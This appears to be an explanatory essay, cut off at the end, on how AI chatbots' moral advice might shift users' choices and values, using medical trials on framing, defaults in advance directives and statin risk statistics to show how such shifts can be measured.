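# Measuring how AI advisors shift the moral choices of the people who consult them

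## What it means for advice to shift a moral choice

An AI advisor is a chatbot, such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude, that a person consults about what to do. Many of the questions people bring are practical, but some are moral, such as whether to tell a friend about a cheating boyfriend. Scientific American's *Please Don't Take Moral Advice from ChatGPT* defines a moral question as one where the course of action bears on our sense of right and wrong. Since about 2023, researchers have run experiments to test whether chatbots' answers change what people choose. Deciding what counts as a change takes some care, so an invented case is useful.

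A 45-year-old woman is offered a better job in a city four hours away. Her 80-year-old father lives near her, has fallen twice this year and depends on her for his shopping and medicines. She is leaning towards staying when she describes all this to a chatbot and asks whether it would be wrong to go. A week later she accepts the job. If she would have turned it down without the conversation, the advice changed her choice, but it could have done so in quite different ways.

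She may have learned from the reply that the town runs a daily home-care service and that her father qualifies for it. His safety matters to her as much as before, but she now believes that her leaving would put him in less danger.

Or she may weigh the same considerations differently. This time the reply argues, without giving her any new facts, that grown children owe their parents care but not their whole working lives. She finds the argument convincing, and from then on she gives less weight to her duty to her father and more to her own career.

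The presentation may also have changed her choice while her beliefs and her weights stayed the same. Suppose that one in ten people in her father's condition has a serious fall within a year of losing daily help (the figure is made up). The reply could say "nine in ten have no serious fall" or "one in ten has a serious fall". It could also present the case for moving before or after the case for staying. If she would go after reading one version and stay after reading the other, the wording or the order determined her choice. Psychologists call a change caused by describing the same facts in different words a framing effect, and one caused by the order of options or facts an order effect.

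An acceptance letter looks the same whatever led her to write it, but the differences show up in what she does later. If she now gives duty less weight, that should show whenever duty and ambition conflict again, for example in whether she gives up a holiday when her father is ill, or in what she tells a colleague in the same position. The fact about home care helps only with decisions about home care. An effect of wording should disappear, or even reverse, once somebody words the same facts differently.

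Real conversations mix these effects, and some cases are hard to classify. A reply that dwells on her father's loneliness gives her no new information, but it may remind her of something she had pushed aside. If his loneliness still matters more to her a month later, her weights seem to have changed. If the thought has faded by the next morning, the effect was closer to one of presentation.

A verdict is a person's judgment on one case, such as "it would be wrong to leave him" or "I would go". Values here are the relative weights a person gives to the considerations that bear on a choice. Advice causes a choice shift when it changes what people choose or judge, and a value shift when it changes those weights. A new factual belief does not count as a value shift.

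Neither kind of shift implies the other. The woman who learns about the home-care service shows a choice shift with no value shift. The argument about what children owe might instead lower the weight she gives to duty, but not enough to change her decision. She still stays, so an experimenter who records only verdicts will record no effect.

Shifting someone's choice is not in itself a fault. People ask for advice because they are at least somewhat ready to change their minds, and an advisor who never changed anyone's would be useless. Learning about the home-care service improves the woman's decision by her own standards. The argument may also improve it, if she had been mistaking guilt for duty. A shift caused by presentation is harder to defend, because presentation gives her no reason to choose as she does, and she would have chosen differently had the same facts been presented another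 way.

A change in her weights is the case most open to dispute. One could ask whether she would stand by the new weights after hearing the best argument on the other side, and whether she knew that the advisor was arguing for an answer. Scale also matters, because a chatbot that leans one way on filial duty could sway a great many people in that direction, whereas a friend with the same firm views sways only a handful. Experiments cannot settle whether a shift is good, but a shift is hard to judge without knowing how large it is and how it came about.

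### Who asks AI for moral advice

Estimates of how common such consultations are depend heavily on what is counted. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues' *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 people, found that about half of US adults used chatbots in February 2026 and one in ten used them for emotional support. The Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), a US survey from May, gives a much larger figure of 27% of adult internet users, but this includes people who had only chatted with an AI for amusement. Of that 27%, 31% had used AI to explore how to deal with major family issues, or about 8% of adult internet users. Conversation records give a figure of a similar order. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reports that people asked what they should do in their own lives in about 6% of Claude conversations,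 most often about health or work.

The people who ask are younger than average. In the Elon University survey behind the 27% figure, 38% of those aged 30 to 49 fell into the group, against 14% of those over 65. *Large Language Models in the UK* (Enock and Margetts, 2026) found that 31% of people in Britain who use chatbots at least weekly turn to them for personal and emotional support, including help with important decisions, and that women do so more than men. *In God We Trust, In AI We Ask* (Zheng, Law and colleagues, 2026) asked 695 Americans directly how often they seek moral advice from a chatbot. Those who were more religious did so more often, largely because they seek moral advice more often from everyone. People can consult a chatbot without trusting it with the decision. Only 23% of US adults told YouGov (2026) that they trust AI a great deal or a fair amount to make ethical decisions.

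These figures show that people ask for advice, but not whether they choose differently afterwards. Anthropic's researchers concede that they cannot tell from transcripts whether Claude changed anyone's mind. Knowing that people like the advice doesn't help much either. In a blind comparison described in Penn Today's *Would you trust AI for ethical advice?*, participants preferred ChatGPT's answers to those of the *New York Times* ethics columnist 59.6% of the time, but people can admire advice and still do what they had already planned.

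### Decision aids as a model

Medicine faced a version of this problem decades before chatbots. A decision aid is a leaflet, video or program that sets out the options and their effects to help a patient choose, without recommending one. These aids suit preference-sensitive decisions, which have more than one reasonable option and where the right one depends on what the person cares about. Whether to take a drug that lowers the chance of a future illness but has daily side effects is often a preference-sensitive decision, whereas whether to take antibiotics for bacterial meningitis is not, since hardly anyone has a good reason to refuse. When a decision is preference-sensitive, two patients with the same risk and knowledge can sensibly choose differently, and so could two daughters with the same father and the same job offer.

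Abhyankar, Volk and colleagues (2013) write in *Balancing the presentation of information and options in patient decision aids* that patients make an informed decision when they consider the consequences of all the available options, assess without bias how likely those consequences are and how much they matter, and then make trade-offs between them. A decision aid should therefore supply the facts and let patients decide how much each consequence matters. To do this it has to be "balanced", which Abhyankar and colleagues define as complete and unbiased in both content and format. An aid is unbalanced if it leaves out a side effect, and it can be unbalanced even with all the facts if it displays them unevenly. They explain that people who face uncertain outcomes and hard trade-offs tend to fall back on rules of thumb, so they take cues from how the information looks and tend to ignore whatever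 is missing.

Perfect balance may be impossible. Stalmeier, Volk and colleagues (2012) acknowledge in *Balancing the Presentation of Information and Options*, a chapter of the international standards for decision aids, that writers have to frame information one way or another. A surgeon's results can be given as survival rates or death rates, and even a page that gives both must put one first. They also report an ongoing dispute over whether an aid should nudge patients when there is strong evidence for one option. Chatbots face both difficulties, because any wording of the father's one-in-ten risk frames it in some way, and some of the questions people bring have a clearly better answer.

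How would anyone know whether an aid is balanced? Abhyankar and colleagues found ten studies that had checked with at least ten respondents, and in all ten the researchers simply asked users for their opinion. The share who called the aid completely balanced ran from 16% to 96%. Six of the aids showed the options side by side, and at least 70% of users judged each of those balanced; for the other four the figure never exceeded 57%. (The aids dealt with different decisions, so the layout may not be the reason.)

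A more basic problem with asking users is that each of them sees only one version. A patient cannot tell whether she would have chosen differently after reading another, so she may rate the aid highly even if its wording swayed her without her noticing. Detecting that influence requires an experiment that gives different people different versions and compares their choices. Medical researchers have run such experiments, which is the main reason to start with their work. Their trials can show how wording and order affect a choice, but not how far a conversation can shift it, because a leaflet is the same for every reader, while a chatbot writes a new reply each time and responds to objections.

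### The statistics needed to read the trials

Nobody can observe the same person making the same choice both with and without the advice. Trials instead compare people who get the advice with a control group who face the same choice but get no advice or read something else. If a trial assigns people to the groups at random, the groups differ only by chance in everything except the advice, so a difference in their choices too large for chance to explain is an effect of the advice.

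Suppose 200 people read about the job and the father. Of the 100 who consult a chatbot, 60 say they would go, compared with 45 of the 100 in the control group. The difference is 15 percentage points, but it would have been somewhat different with another 200 people. Researchers express this uncertainty as a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in 95 of 100 repetitions of the study. Here the range is about 1 to 29 points. If it had included zero, the researchers could not have ruled out that the advice had no effect.

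Many studies use rating scales instead of yes-or-no choices, and the scales differ. To compare results across scales, researchers divide the difference between two group averages by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual answers vary. The result is the standardized effect size, *d*. If advice raises the average rating on a seven-point scale by 0.3 points and the standard deviation is 1.5, *d* is 0.2. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, but small effects can matter when very many people get the same advice.

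For yes-or-no outcomes, many papers report odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. In the invented trial, the odds of going are 60 to 40, or 1.5, with the chatbot and 45 to 55, or about 0.82, without it. The odds ratio is the first divided by the second, about 1.8, and a ratio of 1 would mean no difference.

Odds ratios are easy to misread as ratios of percentages. Enock and Margetts report that, among regular users, the odds of turning to a chatbot for personal support are multiplied by 0.74 for each extra ten years of age. If 31% of a group do so, their odds are 31 to 69, or 0.45. Multiplying by 0.74 gives odds of 0.33, or a share of 25%, for an otherwise similar group ten years older. The share is six percentage points lower, a drop of about a fifth, while the odds are 26% lower.

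## Framing and defaults in treatment and end-of-life decisions

In the classic experiment on wording in medicine, McNeil and colleagues (1982), in *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies*, asked 238 clinic patients with various chronic conditions, 491 graduate students and 424 physicians to imagine that they had lung cancer and to choose between surgery and radiation. Some participants read survival figures, and others read the same statistics as mortality figures. *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1986) reproduces both versions. In the survival version, 90 of 100 surgery patients live through the treatment, 68 are alive after one year and 34 are alive after five. For radiation, the numbers of survivors are 100, 77 and 22. In the mortality version, 10, 32 and 66 surgery patients have died by the same points, compared with 0, 23 and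 78 radiation patients.

Of the 247 people who read the survival version, 18% preferred radiation, compared with 44% of the 336 who read the mortality version. The gap is 26 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 19 to 33. The effect was as large among experienced physicians and business students with statistical training as among clinic patients. Tversky and Kahneman attributed it to the risk of dying during treatment. Cutting the chance of immediate death from 10% to 0% seems a bigger gain than raising the chance of survival from 90% to 100%, although the two are equivalent.

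The decision is preference-sensitive, since surgery offers a better chance of living five years and radiation a better chance of living through the first. One group read about deaths and the other about survival, and nothing in the experiment suggests that they differed in how much they cared about the near future. Their choices alone would make it look as if the people who read about deaths cared more about it. An experimenter who records only one choice can therefore mistake a framing effect for a value shift.

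McNeil and colleagues also varied whether the treatments were named. More people chose surgery when it was identified than when it was not. The name brings to mind whatever people already believe about operations, so this effect is not purely one of wording. The survival-and-mortality effect also does not always run in the same direction. *Numbers do not add up* (2021) examines a reverse pattern in the framing of medical treatments, so the 26-point difference cannot be assumed to hold for other decisions.

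Tversky and Kahneman hold that two descriptions should lead to the same choice if the person would, on reflection, see them as the same problem. The lung cancer experiment recorded only people's responses to the version they were given, so it can't show how they would have responded after reflection.

### Choosing before and after full information

In *Framing options as choice or opportunity*, Abhyankar, Summers and colleagues asked 124 women who worked or studied at the University of Leeds to choose twice. The women's average age was 26. Each imagined that surgeons had removed an early breast cancer and that her doctor now suggested chemotherapy. She could have the standard treatment or join a clinical trial, and the trial described was real. The researchers randomly assigned each woman to one of three versions of the question. The choice version named both options. The opt-in version offered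 an opportunity to take part in the trial, and the opt-out version an opportunity to be removed from it, so a woman who did nothing would be enrolled.

At first 48% of the women preferred the trial, 16% preferred standard treatment and 36% were undecided. The odds of preferring standard treatment to the trial were about a quarter as high with the opt-in question as with the choice question, and about a seventh as high with the opt-out question. These estimates are rough (for opt-in, the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.07 to 0.95), but they are in the same direction. Abhyankar and colleagues think that people concentrate on whatever option the question names. The daughter with the job offer asked the chatbot whether it would be wrong to go, which names going but not staying, and a chatbot that answers the question as she put it will keep that framing.

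The women then read a table comparing the trial and the standard treatment in adjacent columns, with a row for each kind of information, and chose again. This time 76% chose the trial and 24% chose standard treatment, with no detectable difference between the three versions of the question. Of the roughly 79 women who had stated a definite preference at the start, about 13 (16%) switched, 10% to the trial and 6% to standard treatment. The version of the question had no detectable effect on how many switched.

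The researchers would have concluded that wording decides who joins a trial if they had measured only the women's first preferences, and that wording has no effect if they had measured only the final choices. With both measurements, they could see that the wording biased the women's first reactions but that the bias was gone by the time they decided. Information also changed some women's minds, whichever question they had read. Abhyankar and colleagues therefore warn against tailoring information to a patient's first preference, which a chatbot would do if it took a user's opening remark as her settled view.

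It is less clear how much of the convergence the table caused. Every woman read it, so no group answered the second question without it. The second question also dropped the "undecided" option. Because the wording had affected how many women were undecided, making them choose may explain some of the convergence. With about 41 women per group, the study would have missed a true difference of 15 percentage points in the final choices more than half the time. The decision was also hypothetical, and far more women chose the trial than do so in real life. *A systematic review of risk communication in clinical trials* (Coyle, Gillies and colleagues, 2020) found only seven studies on how to present risks to people deciding whether to join a trial. All seven were hypothetical, and their results conflicted.

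One effect of the wording persisted after the table. In a final questionnaire, women who had read the opt-out question were more inclined than those who had read the choice question to think that their doctor and the people important to them would favour the trial. They had apparently taken the default as a hint about what others wanted. This is a change in beliefs rather than weights, and it makes any experiment with defaults harder to interpret.

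### Defaults in advance directives

An advance directive is a document stating what care a person wants if they become too ill to say. Many such forms ask for an overall goal, a choice that depends heavily on the person's values. The goal may be to live as long as possible, even with more suffering, or to relieve pain, even if that shortens their life.

Halpern, Loewenstein and colleagues (2013), in *Default Options In Advance Directives Influence How Patients Set Goals*, gave real, legally valid directives to 132 outpatients with incurable diseases of the chest, mostly of the lungs. On one version, the options to make comfort care the goal and decline life support, such as feeding tubes, were already marked with an X. On another, the options to extend life and accept life support were already marked. The standard version had no marks. Patients could overrule a mark by crossing it out and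 initialling another option, and they all knew that different forms existed and that they could change their choices at any time.

Among patients who returned a form, 77% chose comfort care when it was the default, 61% when nothing was marked and 43% when extending life was the default. Many patients overrode the default, but each default shifted the choice of about one patient in six compared with the unmarked form. Specific treatments followed the same pattern. For example, 54%, 45% and 26% declined a feeding tube, in the same order.

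After the patients returned their forms, an investigator telephoned them, explained the defaults and how the other versions differed, read back their choices and asked whether they wanted to change anything. Only two of 95 reconsidered. One changed only the person who would make decisions on his behalf, and the other never sent back a new form. Two months later, satisfaction was above 4.5 out of 5 in all three groups, with no significant difference between them.

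The trial was small, and more than a quarter of the patients never returned a form. *Effect of default options in advance directives on hospital-free days* (Halpern, Small and colleagues, 2020) repeated the trial at 20 clinics with 515 patients, 492 of whom could be analysed. The table gives the share of patients in each trial who chose comfort care. The "all patients" rows count everyone who did not return a form as not choosing comfort care, which makes the differences look smaller.

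| | Comfort default | No default | Life-extending default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halpern and colleagues (2013), forms returned | 77% | 61% | 43% |
| The same trial, all patients | 50% | 47% | 31% |
| Halpern and colleagues (2020), forms returned | 63.5% | 49.5% | 37.5% |
| The same trial, all patients | 33.9% | 28.5% | 22.0% |

The larger trial also followed patients' health for a median of 18 months. The main outcome, hospital-free days, had a median of 554 with the comfort default, 550 with the life-extending default and 486 with the standard form. But the researchers could conclude only that neither default did worse than the standard form. Quality of life, hospital admissions, place of death and the cost of inpatient care did not differ between the groups.

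The form changed what people asked for near death but not the care they received. This is partly because the two defaults produced a difference in recorded goals of only 12 in 100 patients when everyone was counted, and because a directive takes effect only when a patient can no longer decide. A real change in what people write down may therefore have little effect on what happens to them.

In both American trials, the marked option was also listed first, at least for the overall goal in the 2013 trial, so some of the effect could come from position. Ye, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Structuring healthcare advance directives*, separated the effect of marking from that of position in a study of 179 advanced cancer patients in Shandong, China. When comfort care was listed first, 16.3% chose it if it was unmarked and 32.6% if it was marked, so marking alone doubled the share. The patients knew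 that their answers would not affect their treatment, which may have made them more willing to leave the form unchanged.

### Unformed values or overridden ones

A default effect of this size has two possible explanations. Many patients may have had no settled view about trading comfort against time and formed one while filling in the form, using the X as a starting point. Or the form may have led them to choose against a view they already held, because they skimmed it, found crossing things out a nuisance, or took the X for medical advice. Halpern and colleagues favour the first explanation. People rarely make end-of-life choices and get little chance to learn whether they chose well, so their preferences may not be "deep-seated".

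The telephone calls partly support this. If the defaults had overridden the settled views of one patient in six, that would be perhaps ten of those who returned a marked form, and a few of them would probably have objected when they learned what had happened. None changed a decision about care. But changing one probably took some effort, since a directive needs the signatures of two witnesses or a notary, and people don't always like to tell a researcher that a form misled them.

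Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues made it much easier for participants to revise their choices in *Warning: You are about to be nudged* (2015). They asked Carnegie Mellon alumni and *New York Times* readers to complete a hypothetical directive with either a comfort or a life-prolonging default. Some learned about the defaults before they filled it in and others only afterwards. Everyone then completed a second form with no default selected. Participants learned that other people had received the opposite default, so they had little reason to read theirs as a recommendation.

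Across five treatments, including dialysis and resuscitation, people who weren't warned about the default in advance chose the comfort option an average of 46.9% of the time when it was the default and 30.2% when the life-prolonging option was, a gap of about 17 points. With a warning, the gap was about 10 points. Among people who learned of the default afterwards, the gap was still 11 points on a second form with no default, so disclosure and an easy chance to choose again removed about a third of the effect.

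The missing third seems to be people whose views the first form had overridden, or who had not bothered to change it. The remainder is harder to interpret. Those people may have had no prior view and adopted the one the form suggested, or they may equally have had a view, chosen against it, and then stuck to their answer to be consistent. More than three quarters of the participants chose comfort as their overall goal under every default, with or without a warning, but defaults did shift their choices about feeding tubes and ventilators. People seem to resist a default when they know what they want, and the participants probably knew less about what they wanted from these treatments. In Halpern's study, by contrast, defaults shifted patients' overall goals too. Loewenstein and colleagues suggest that their own well-educated participants had firmer preferences.

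The most direct way to separate the explanations better would be to ask patients twice, well before they see a form, what matters to them. If a patient ranks comfort above survival in March and again in April, then leaves a life-extending default in place in May, the form has probably overridden a settled value. If her ranking changes between March and April, there was little for the form to override. Abhyankar and colleagues did not measure attitudes beforehand because the questions might influence the choice by bringing certain values to mind, so a comparison group should skip them.

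Researchers could also put the opposite default on the second form. Patients with no settled view should follow the new default about as readily as the old one. Patients whose preference was overridden by the first default should return to what they wanted, then choose it again on a third form whatever the default. If patients keep their first answer against the new default, they may have formed a view through the first form, or they may be protecting an earlier commitment. To tell which, researchers would need to ask them a month later about a different decision with the same trade-off.

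Asking people to think harder seems less informative. *Intuitive vs Deliberative Approaches to Making Decisions About Life Support* reports a randomized trial in which seriously ill hospital patients either deliberated about life support or had to answer by intuition. The two groups did not differ in their choices for four imagined states of illness. Patients may have known their values well enough to answer at once, or deliberation may not have helped them find any.

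### Whether an aid may steer people

Defenders of steering argue that a form with no option pre-selected still has a default. If a patient leaves it blank, relatives and doctors decide, and routine care tends to extend life. Most patients who filled in Halpern's standard forms in 2013 chose comfort, so he and his colleagues suspect that this default does not suit them. In GeriPal's *Is nudging patients ethical*, a podcast for clinicians, Halpern describes telling the families of very sick patients that doctors would not normally attempt chest compressions, and asking whether that seems reasonable. He thinks this spares relatives a painful decision and still lets them object.

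The bioethicist Jennifer Blumenthal-Barby and her colleagues think that decision aids should usually be even-handed but may sometimes favour an option, according to Baylor College of Medicine's release *'Nudge' can be ethical choice*. One of their examples, in the copy of the release at Medical News Today, is monitoring an early prostate cancer instead of treating it at once, a reasonable option that doctors often fail to offer. An aid that favoured monitoring would correct an existing slant.

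The standards for decision aids rest on the opposing view. In their review of balance, Abhyankar and colleagues require an aid to present positive and negative information with equal weight and without judging it. Some developers go further. Blumenthal-Barby recalls on the podcast that she suggested telling patients which option fitted their ratings of what mattered to them. The developers she worked with refused because they considered this too directive. Chatbot users often ask for this kind of advice. Other critics object to secrecy. Loewenstein and colleagues cite a 2011 House of Lords report that makes covertness a main test of whether a nudge is defensible, and the philosopher Luc Bovens, who thought that defaults "typically work best in the dark".

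Loewenstein and colleagues present their results as an answer to the worry that defaults influence people secretly, since an institution can announce a default and keep much of its effect. This is a fair response to that worry, but the same results should disturb a critic who cares less about secrecy than about who is really making the decision, because people who knew about the default were still influenced by it.

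Many forms cannot avoid having a default, but that does not settle which default to use, and one that suits most patients may be wrong for a particular patient. In the 2013 trial, marking comfort care as the default raised the share who chose it from 61% to 77%. Among the additional 16 in every 100, patients with no settled view may have lost little and been spared some suffering, but any who wanted to live as long as possible signed a legal document asking for something else. The researchers did not record what patients valued before they saw the form, so the trial cannot show how many patients were in each group.

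## Risk presentation: the statin trials

Unlike the advance-directive trials, *The Effect of Alternative Summary Statistics for Communicating Risk Reduction on Decisions* (Carling, Kristoffersen and colleagues, 2009) recorded what people valued beforehand. It reports an online trial about statins, pills that lower cholesterol and so reduce the risk of heart disease. The 2,978 adults first rated what mattered to them, then read one of six versions of the information about the pills' benefit, and then chose whether they would take them. For someone at fairly low risk, this is a preference-sensitive decision, so people who worry more about heart disease and less about the bother of treatment should choose statins more often. The trial tested whether that held for every version, and whether any version led more people to accept the pills regardless of what they cared about.

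### Six descriptions of one benefit

Participants imagined that they had high cholesterol and that their doctor had offered them statins. They would have to take a pill every day and pay $50 a month themselves. They rated getting heart disease, paying the extra $50 and taking a daily pill on scales from 0 ("No problem") to 100 ("Very difficult"). The website then randomly assigned each person to one statistic and asked for a decision.

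All six statistics came from the same two numbers. A person whose only risk factor is high cholesterol has about a 6% chance of developing heart disease within ten years, and statins cut that chance by 30%. The 30% is the relative risk reduction, the share of the original risk that the treatment removes. To find out how much the person's own chance changes, multiply the two:

0.06 × 0.30 = 0.018

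The risk falls from 6% to 4.2%, an absolute risk reduction of 1.8 percentage points. "Cuts your risk by 30%" and "cuts your risk by 1.8 percentage points" are both true, but the first sounds much larger.

The other four statistics are also absolute measures. Event rates give the risk without treatment (6%) and with it (4.2%). The same rates can be given as counts of people: of 1,000 people like this, 60 develop heart disease without statins and 42 with them. Carling and colleagues call this format "natural frequencies", but *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes* (Trevena, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues, 2013) reserves that term for chains of linked events, such as a disease and then a positive test, so "whole numbers" is clearer. The number needed to treat is how many people must take statins for ten years to prevent one case of heart disease, which is 1 ÷ 0.018, or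 about 56. "Tablets needed to take" is the number of pills those people take in that time, roughly 200,000 for each case prevented.

### The intercept and the slope

Value-choice concordance is how closely people's choices follow their stated values. It can be poor even when the stakes are high. *How to better communicate medical numbers* (Schwitzer, 2025) quotes the researcher Angie Fagerlin on cancer patients who said survival mattered most to them and then chose the treatment most likely to lead to an earlier death. Fagerlin thinks one problem was that they did not understand the numbers.

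With those patients the mismatch was plain, because one treatment was clearly worse by the standard they had named. Nobody can say that of a particular person who accepts or refuses statins. Carling and colleagues therefore looked for a pattern across many people. They first combined each person's three ratings into a relative importance score:

score = rating for heart disease − (rating for cost + rating for daily pill)

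A higher score means the person cares more about avoiding heart disease relative to the burdens of treatment. Someone who rates heart disease at 80, cost at 30 and the pill at 20 has a score of 30, close to the median of 31. The middle half of the participants scored between −1 and 60.

For each of the six groups, they then fitted a line:

log odds of choosing statins = intercept + slope × score

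The log odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. They are zero when half of the people choose statins, positive when more than half do and negative when fewer do. A straight line fitted to percentages could predict that 110% of people would choose statins, and using log odds avoids this.

The slope is how much the log odds of accepting statins rise with each extra point on the score. A steeper slope means that choices follow values more closely. If the slope were zero, people who dread heart disease would be no more likely to accept statins than people who hate taking pills. The intercept is the log odds for someone with a score of zero. If two groups have the same slope but one has a higher intercept, people in that group are more likely to accept statins than people in the other group with the same values.

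For the people who read the relative figure, the published odds imply an intercept of about 0.69, and the slope was 0.015. At the median score of 31, the log odds are 0.69 + 0.015 × 31, or about 1.16, which gives odds of 3.2 and a predicted 76% accepting. For the five absolute groups combined, the intercept is about −0.14 and the slope is 0.011. Their log odds at the median score are −0.14 + 0.011 × 31, or about 0.20, which gives a predicted 55% accepting.

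### What people chose

Overall, 74% of those who read the relative figure chose statins, compared with 51% to 56% in the five groups that read absolute figures. The table gives each group's slope and the fitted line's predicted share choosing statins at the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of participants' scores.

| Statistic | Slope | Low score (−1) | Middle score (31) | High score (60) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
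| Relative risk reduction | 0.015 | 66% | 76% | 84% |
| Absolute risk reduction | 0.009 | 45% | 53% | 59% |
| Number needed to treat | 0.010 | 49% | 57% | 65% |
| Event rates | 0.013 | 44% | 54% | 63% |
| Tablets needed to take | 0.011 | 49% | 58% | 65% |
| Whole numbers | 0.011 | 44% | 53% | 62% |
| All five absolute statistics | 0.011 | 46% | 55% | 63% |

The gap between the relative figure and the absolute ones is 20 or 21 percentage points at all three scores, which is large compared with the effect of people's values. People with a low score who read the relative figure were slightly more likely to accept statins (66%) than people with a high score who read an absolute one (63%). Near the middle of the range, the relative figure raised the log odds of accepting by 0.88. The log odds rose by 0.011 per point on the score, so it would take a difference of 80 points to match the effect of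 the relative figure, and the middle half of the participants spanned only 61.

The slope for the relative figure was, if anything, steeper than the others, although the difference is within what chance could produce. People who read the relative figure took their values into account, but at every level of the score more of them said yes than people who read the other statistics. Researchers who judged the six statistics only by how well choices tracked values would have missed this increase and rated the relative figure well. Comparing only the percentages who said yes would have revealed the increase, but not whether the relative figure had swayed everyone or only those who already worried most about heart disease.

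Participants' own reports gave little sign of a problem. In each group, 56% to 62% of participants were highly confident in their decision, with no detectable difference between groups. Of those who read the relative figure, 78% said they understood the information well, which was about average for the trial, though lower than the 86% among those who read whole numbers.

People may even like the relative figure best. *How Should the Impact of Different Presentations of Treatment Effects…* (Carling, Kristoffersen and colleagues, 2008) reports a 2002 pilot with 770 people. After deciding whether they would take statins, participants saw all six statistics. 51% preferred the relative figure, and 25% preferred whole numbers, the next most popular format. Yet 86% of the people who had been given the relative figure chose statins, compared with 60% to 69% in the other groups. The preference was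 weaker in the main trial, where 30% favoured the relative figure and 31% whole numbers. Either way, a designer who polled users to pick a format could easily choose the one that shifts decisions most.

The pilot also gave a misleading slope for event rates. It was nearly flat, at 0.005, as if people who read event rates had ignored their own values. In the main trial the slope was 0.013, the steepest of the absolute statistics. The pilot had only about 130 people per group, enough to detect a large difference in how many people accept a treatment but too few to measure a slope well.

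### Whether the values moved

Participants rated their values before they saw a statistic, so the comparison at equal scores is fair. The design had a small flaw, because participants could change earlier answers until they made their decision. The average score was about 5 points higher in the relative group than in the others. This may be chance, or a few people may have revised their ratings after reading the statistic. But a 5-point difference in score corresponds to only about one percentage point of acceptance, and the model already adjusts for the score.

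The trial therefore shows that the relative figure changed people's choices independently of the values they had stated earlier. It cannot show whether those values then changed, because participants rated them only once. One person might have given heart disease 60 at the start, read about a 30% cut, and decided that heart disease mattered more than she had realized, which would be a value shift. Another might have kept the same weights but believed that the pills did more than they do. The trial would have recorded the same yes for both.

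A change in belief seems the more likely explanation for most of the gap. The survival and mortality tables in the lung cancer experiment contained the same information, but a relative reduction on its own contains less than an absolute one. A 30% reduction lowers a 20% risk by 6 percentage points and a 1% risk by 0.3 points, so a reader who doesn't know the starting risk has to guess the size of the benefit. There is also direct evidence that people think a treatment more effective when they read a relative difference than when they read absolute ones. Benda, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues (2025) rate this evidence as strong in *How Difference Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2*, a systematic review of 101 studies, though only two findings address this comparison of numbers.

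An experiment on BBC News readers complicates this. For *The benefits of providing absolute rather than relative risks*, Farmer, Freeman and colleagues (2026) worked with the BBC on two versions of a real 2019 story about mushrooms and mild cognitive impairment. One version said that eating mushrooms lowered the risk by 50%. The other said that about 9 in 100 people who ate more than two portions a week had the condition, compared with 19 in 100 of those who ate less than one. When 189 readers of the first version estimated the absolute risks, their median guesses were 9 and 17 in 100, close to the actual figures. Individual guesses were much less accurate, with a typical error of 11 in 100 for the higher risk. Readers of the absolute version, who only had to remember the number, typically made no error.

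If readers of the statin figure had guessed like this, some would have overestimated the benefit and others underestimated it, and it isn't obvious why acceptance should rise by 20 points. People may overestimate a 6% risk more than a 19% risk, or they may never convert the percentage and just respond to "30%" as a big number. Farmer and colleagues did not ask anyone to make a choice, so their experiment can't show which explanation is right. They cite an earlier study in which only 28% of patients could work out the absolute benefit of a medicine even when given both the starting risk and the relative change, which favours the second explanation.

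Two more questions in the statin trial would have helped show whether the statistic changed participants' beliefs or their values. After reading the statistic but before choosing, participants could have estimated how many people in 100 would get heart disease with and without the pills, and then rated the three consequences again. Higher estimates with unchanged ratings would point to a change in beliefs, while changed ratings would point to a change in values. Asking for the new ratings after the choice would be less useful, since people may adjust their ratings to fit what they have just decided.

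### No correct share

The trial shows that the formats led to different choices. It does not establish that the absolute groups chose correctly or that the relative figure led an extra fifth of people to choose wrongly, because the score does not measure what share of people should have accepted.

The three ratings have no common unit, so although they are good enough to rank people, they can't be used to work out what any one person should do. In the pilot, Carling and colleagues tried four ways of combining them, including one that weighted each consequence by its probability, as expected utility theory recommends. For the person who rated heart disease 80, cost 30 and the pill 20, this method gives a benefit of 80 × 0.018, or about 1.4, against certain burdens totalling 50. By this calculation she should refuse the pill, and so should almost everyone else. But a rating of 20 for a daily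 pill surely does not mean that taking it is a quarter as bad as heart disease. All four methods predicted choices about equally well, so the researchers used the simplest.

Other researchers have used different benchmarks. Stovring, Gyrd-Hansen and colleagues (2008), in *Communicating effectiveness of intervention for chronic diseases*, had 1,169 Danes choose after reading one format and again after seeing four formats together with a picture, and treated the second choice as the benchmark. In the trial reported in *Communication of information on benefits and harms of multiple competing medical interventions*, researchers gave 2,178 adults a set of preferences and asked them to pick a fictional treatment for social anxiety based on those preferences. Assigning preferences lets researchers determine which choice fits best, but they can't learn from such a trial whether information changes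 what people themselves care about.

### Volunteers with an imaginary illness

Nobody in either trial paid $50 or took a pill. About two thirds of the participants in the main trial had little or no personal experience of heart disease or high cholesterol, so many of them were rating burdens and dangers they had never thought about. Their scores may have been rough guesses, which would flatten the slopes and could increase the effect of the format. A patient who has watched a parent recover from a heart attack might be harder to sway. The researchers found no sign that personal relevance changed the results, but the topic was highly relevant to few participants.

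The participants, who had found the study through links, emails and friends, were also unusually well educated. In the main trial, 63% had at least 17 years of education, and 71% answered both questions on a numeracy test correctly. Adjusting for numeracy barely changed the estimates, but only 5% of participants got both questions wrong, so the trial provides little evidence about people who struggle with numbers. The pilot gives some reason for concern, because 75% of its least numerate participants chose statins, compared with 62% of the most numerate.

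Recruitment was hard. For the pilot, a company emailed about 700,000 Americans, and 782 people finished. For the main trial, the researchers wanted 750 to 800 people per group but stopped after two years with about 500. They stopped before looking at the results, so the decision could not have favoured any particular finding. The shortfall hardly matters for the main result, because the effect was large and clear of chance. The odds of choosing statins were 2.4 times as high with the relative figure, with a confidence interval of 1.8 to 3.2 after adjusting for several tests.

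The trial gives only weak evidence that the absolute statistics all had similar slopes. The difference between the slope for absolute risk reduction and the slopes for the other four could have been anywhere from −0.008 to 0.004, and the slope itself is only about 0.011. One of these formats could therefore weaken the link between values and choices by more than half without the trial detecting it. A study of how a chatbot changes that link will need more participants than Carling and colleagues had, or a better measure of values than three ratings.

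### Current advice on presenting risk

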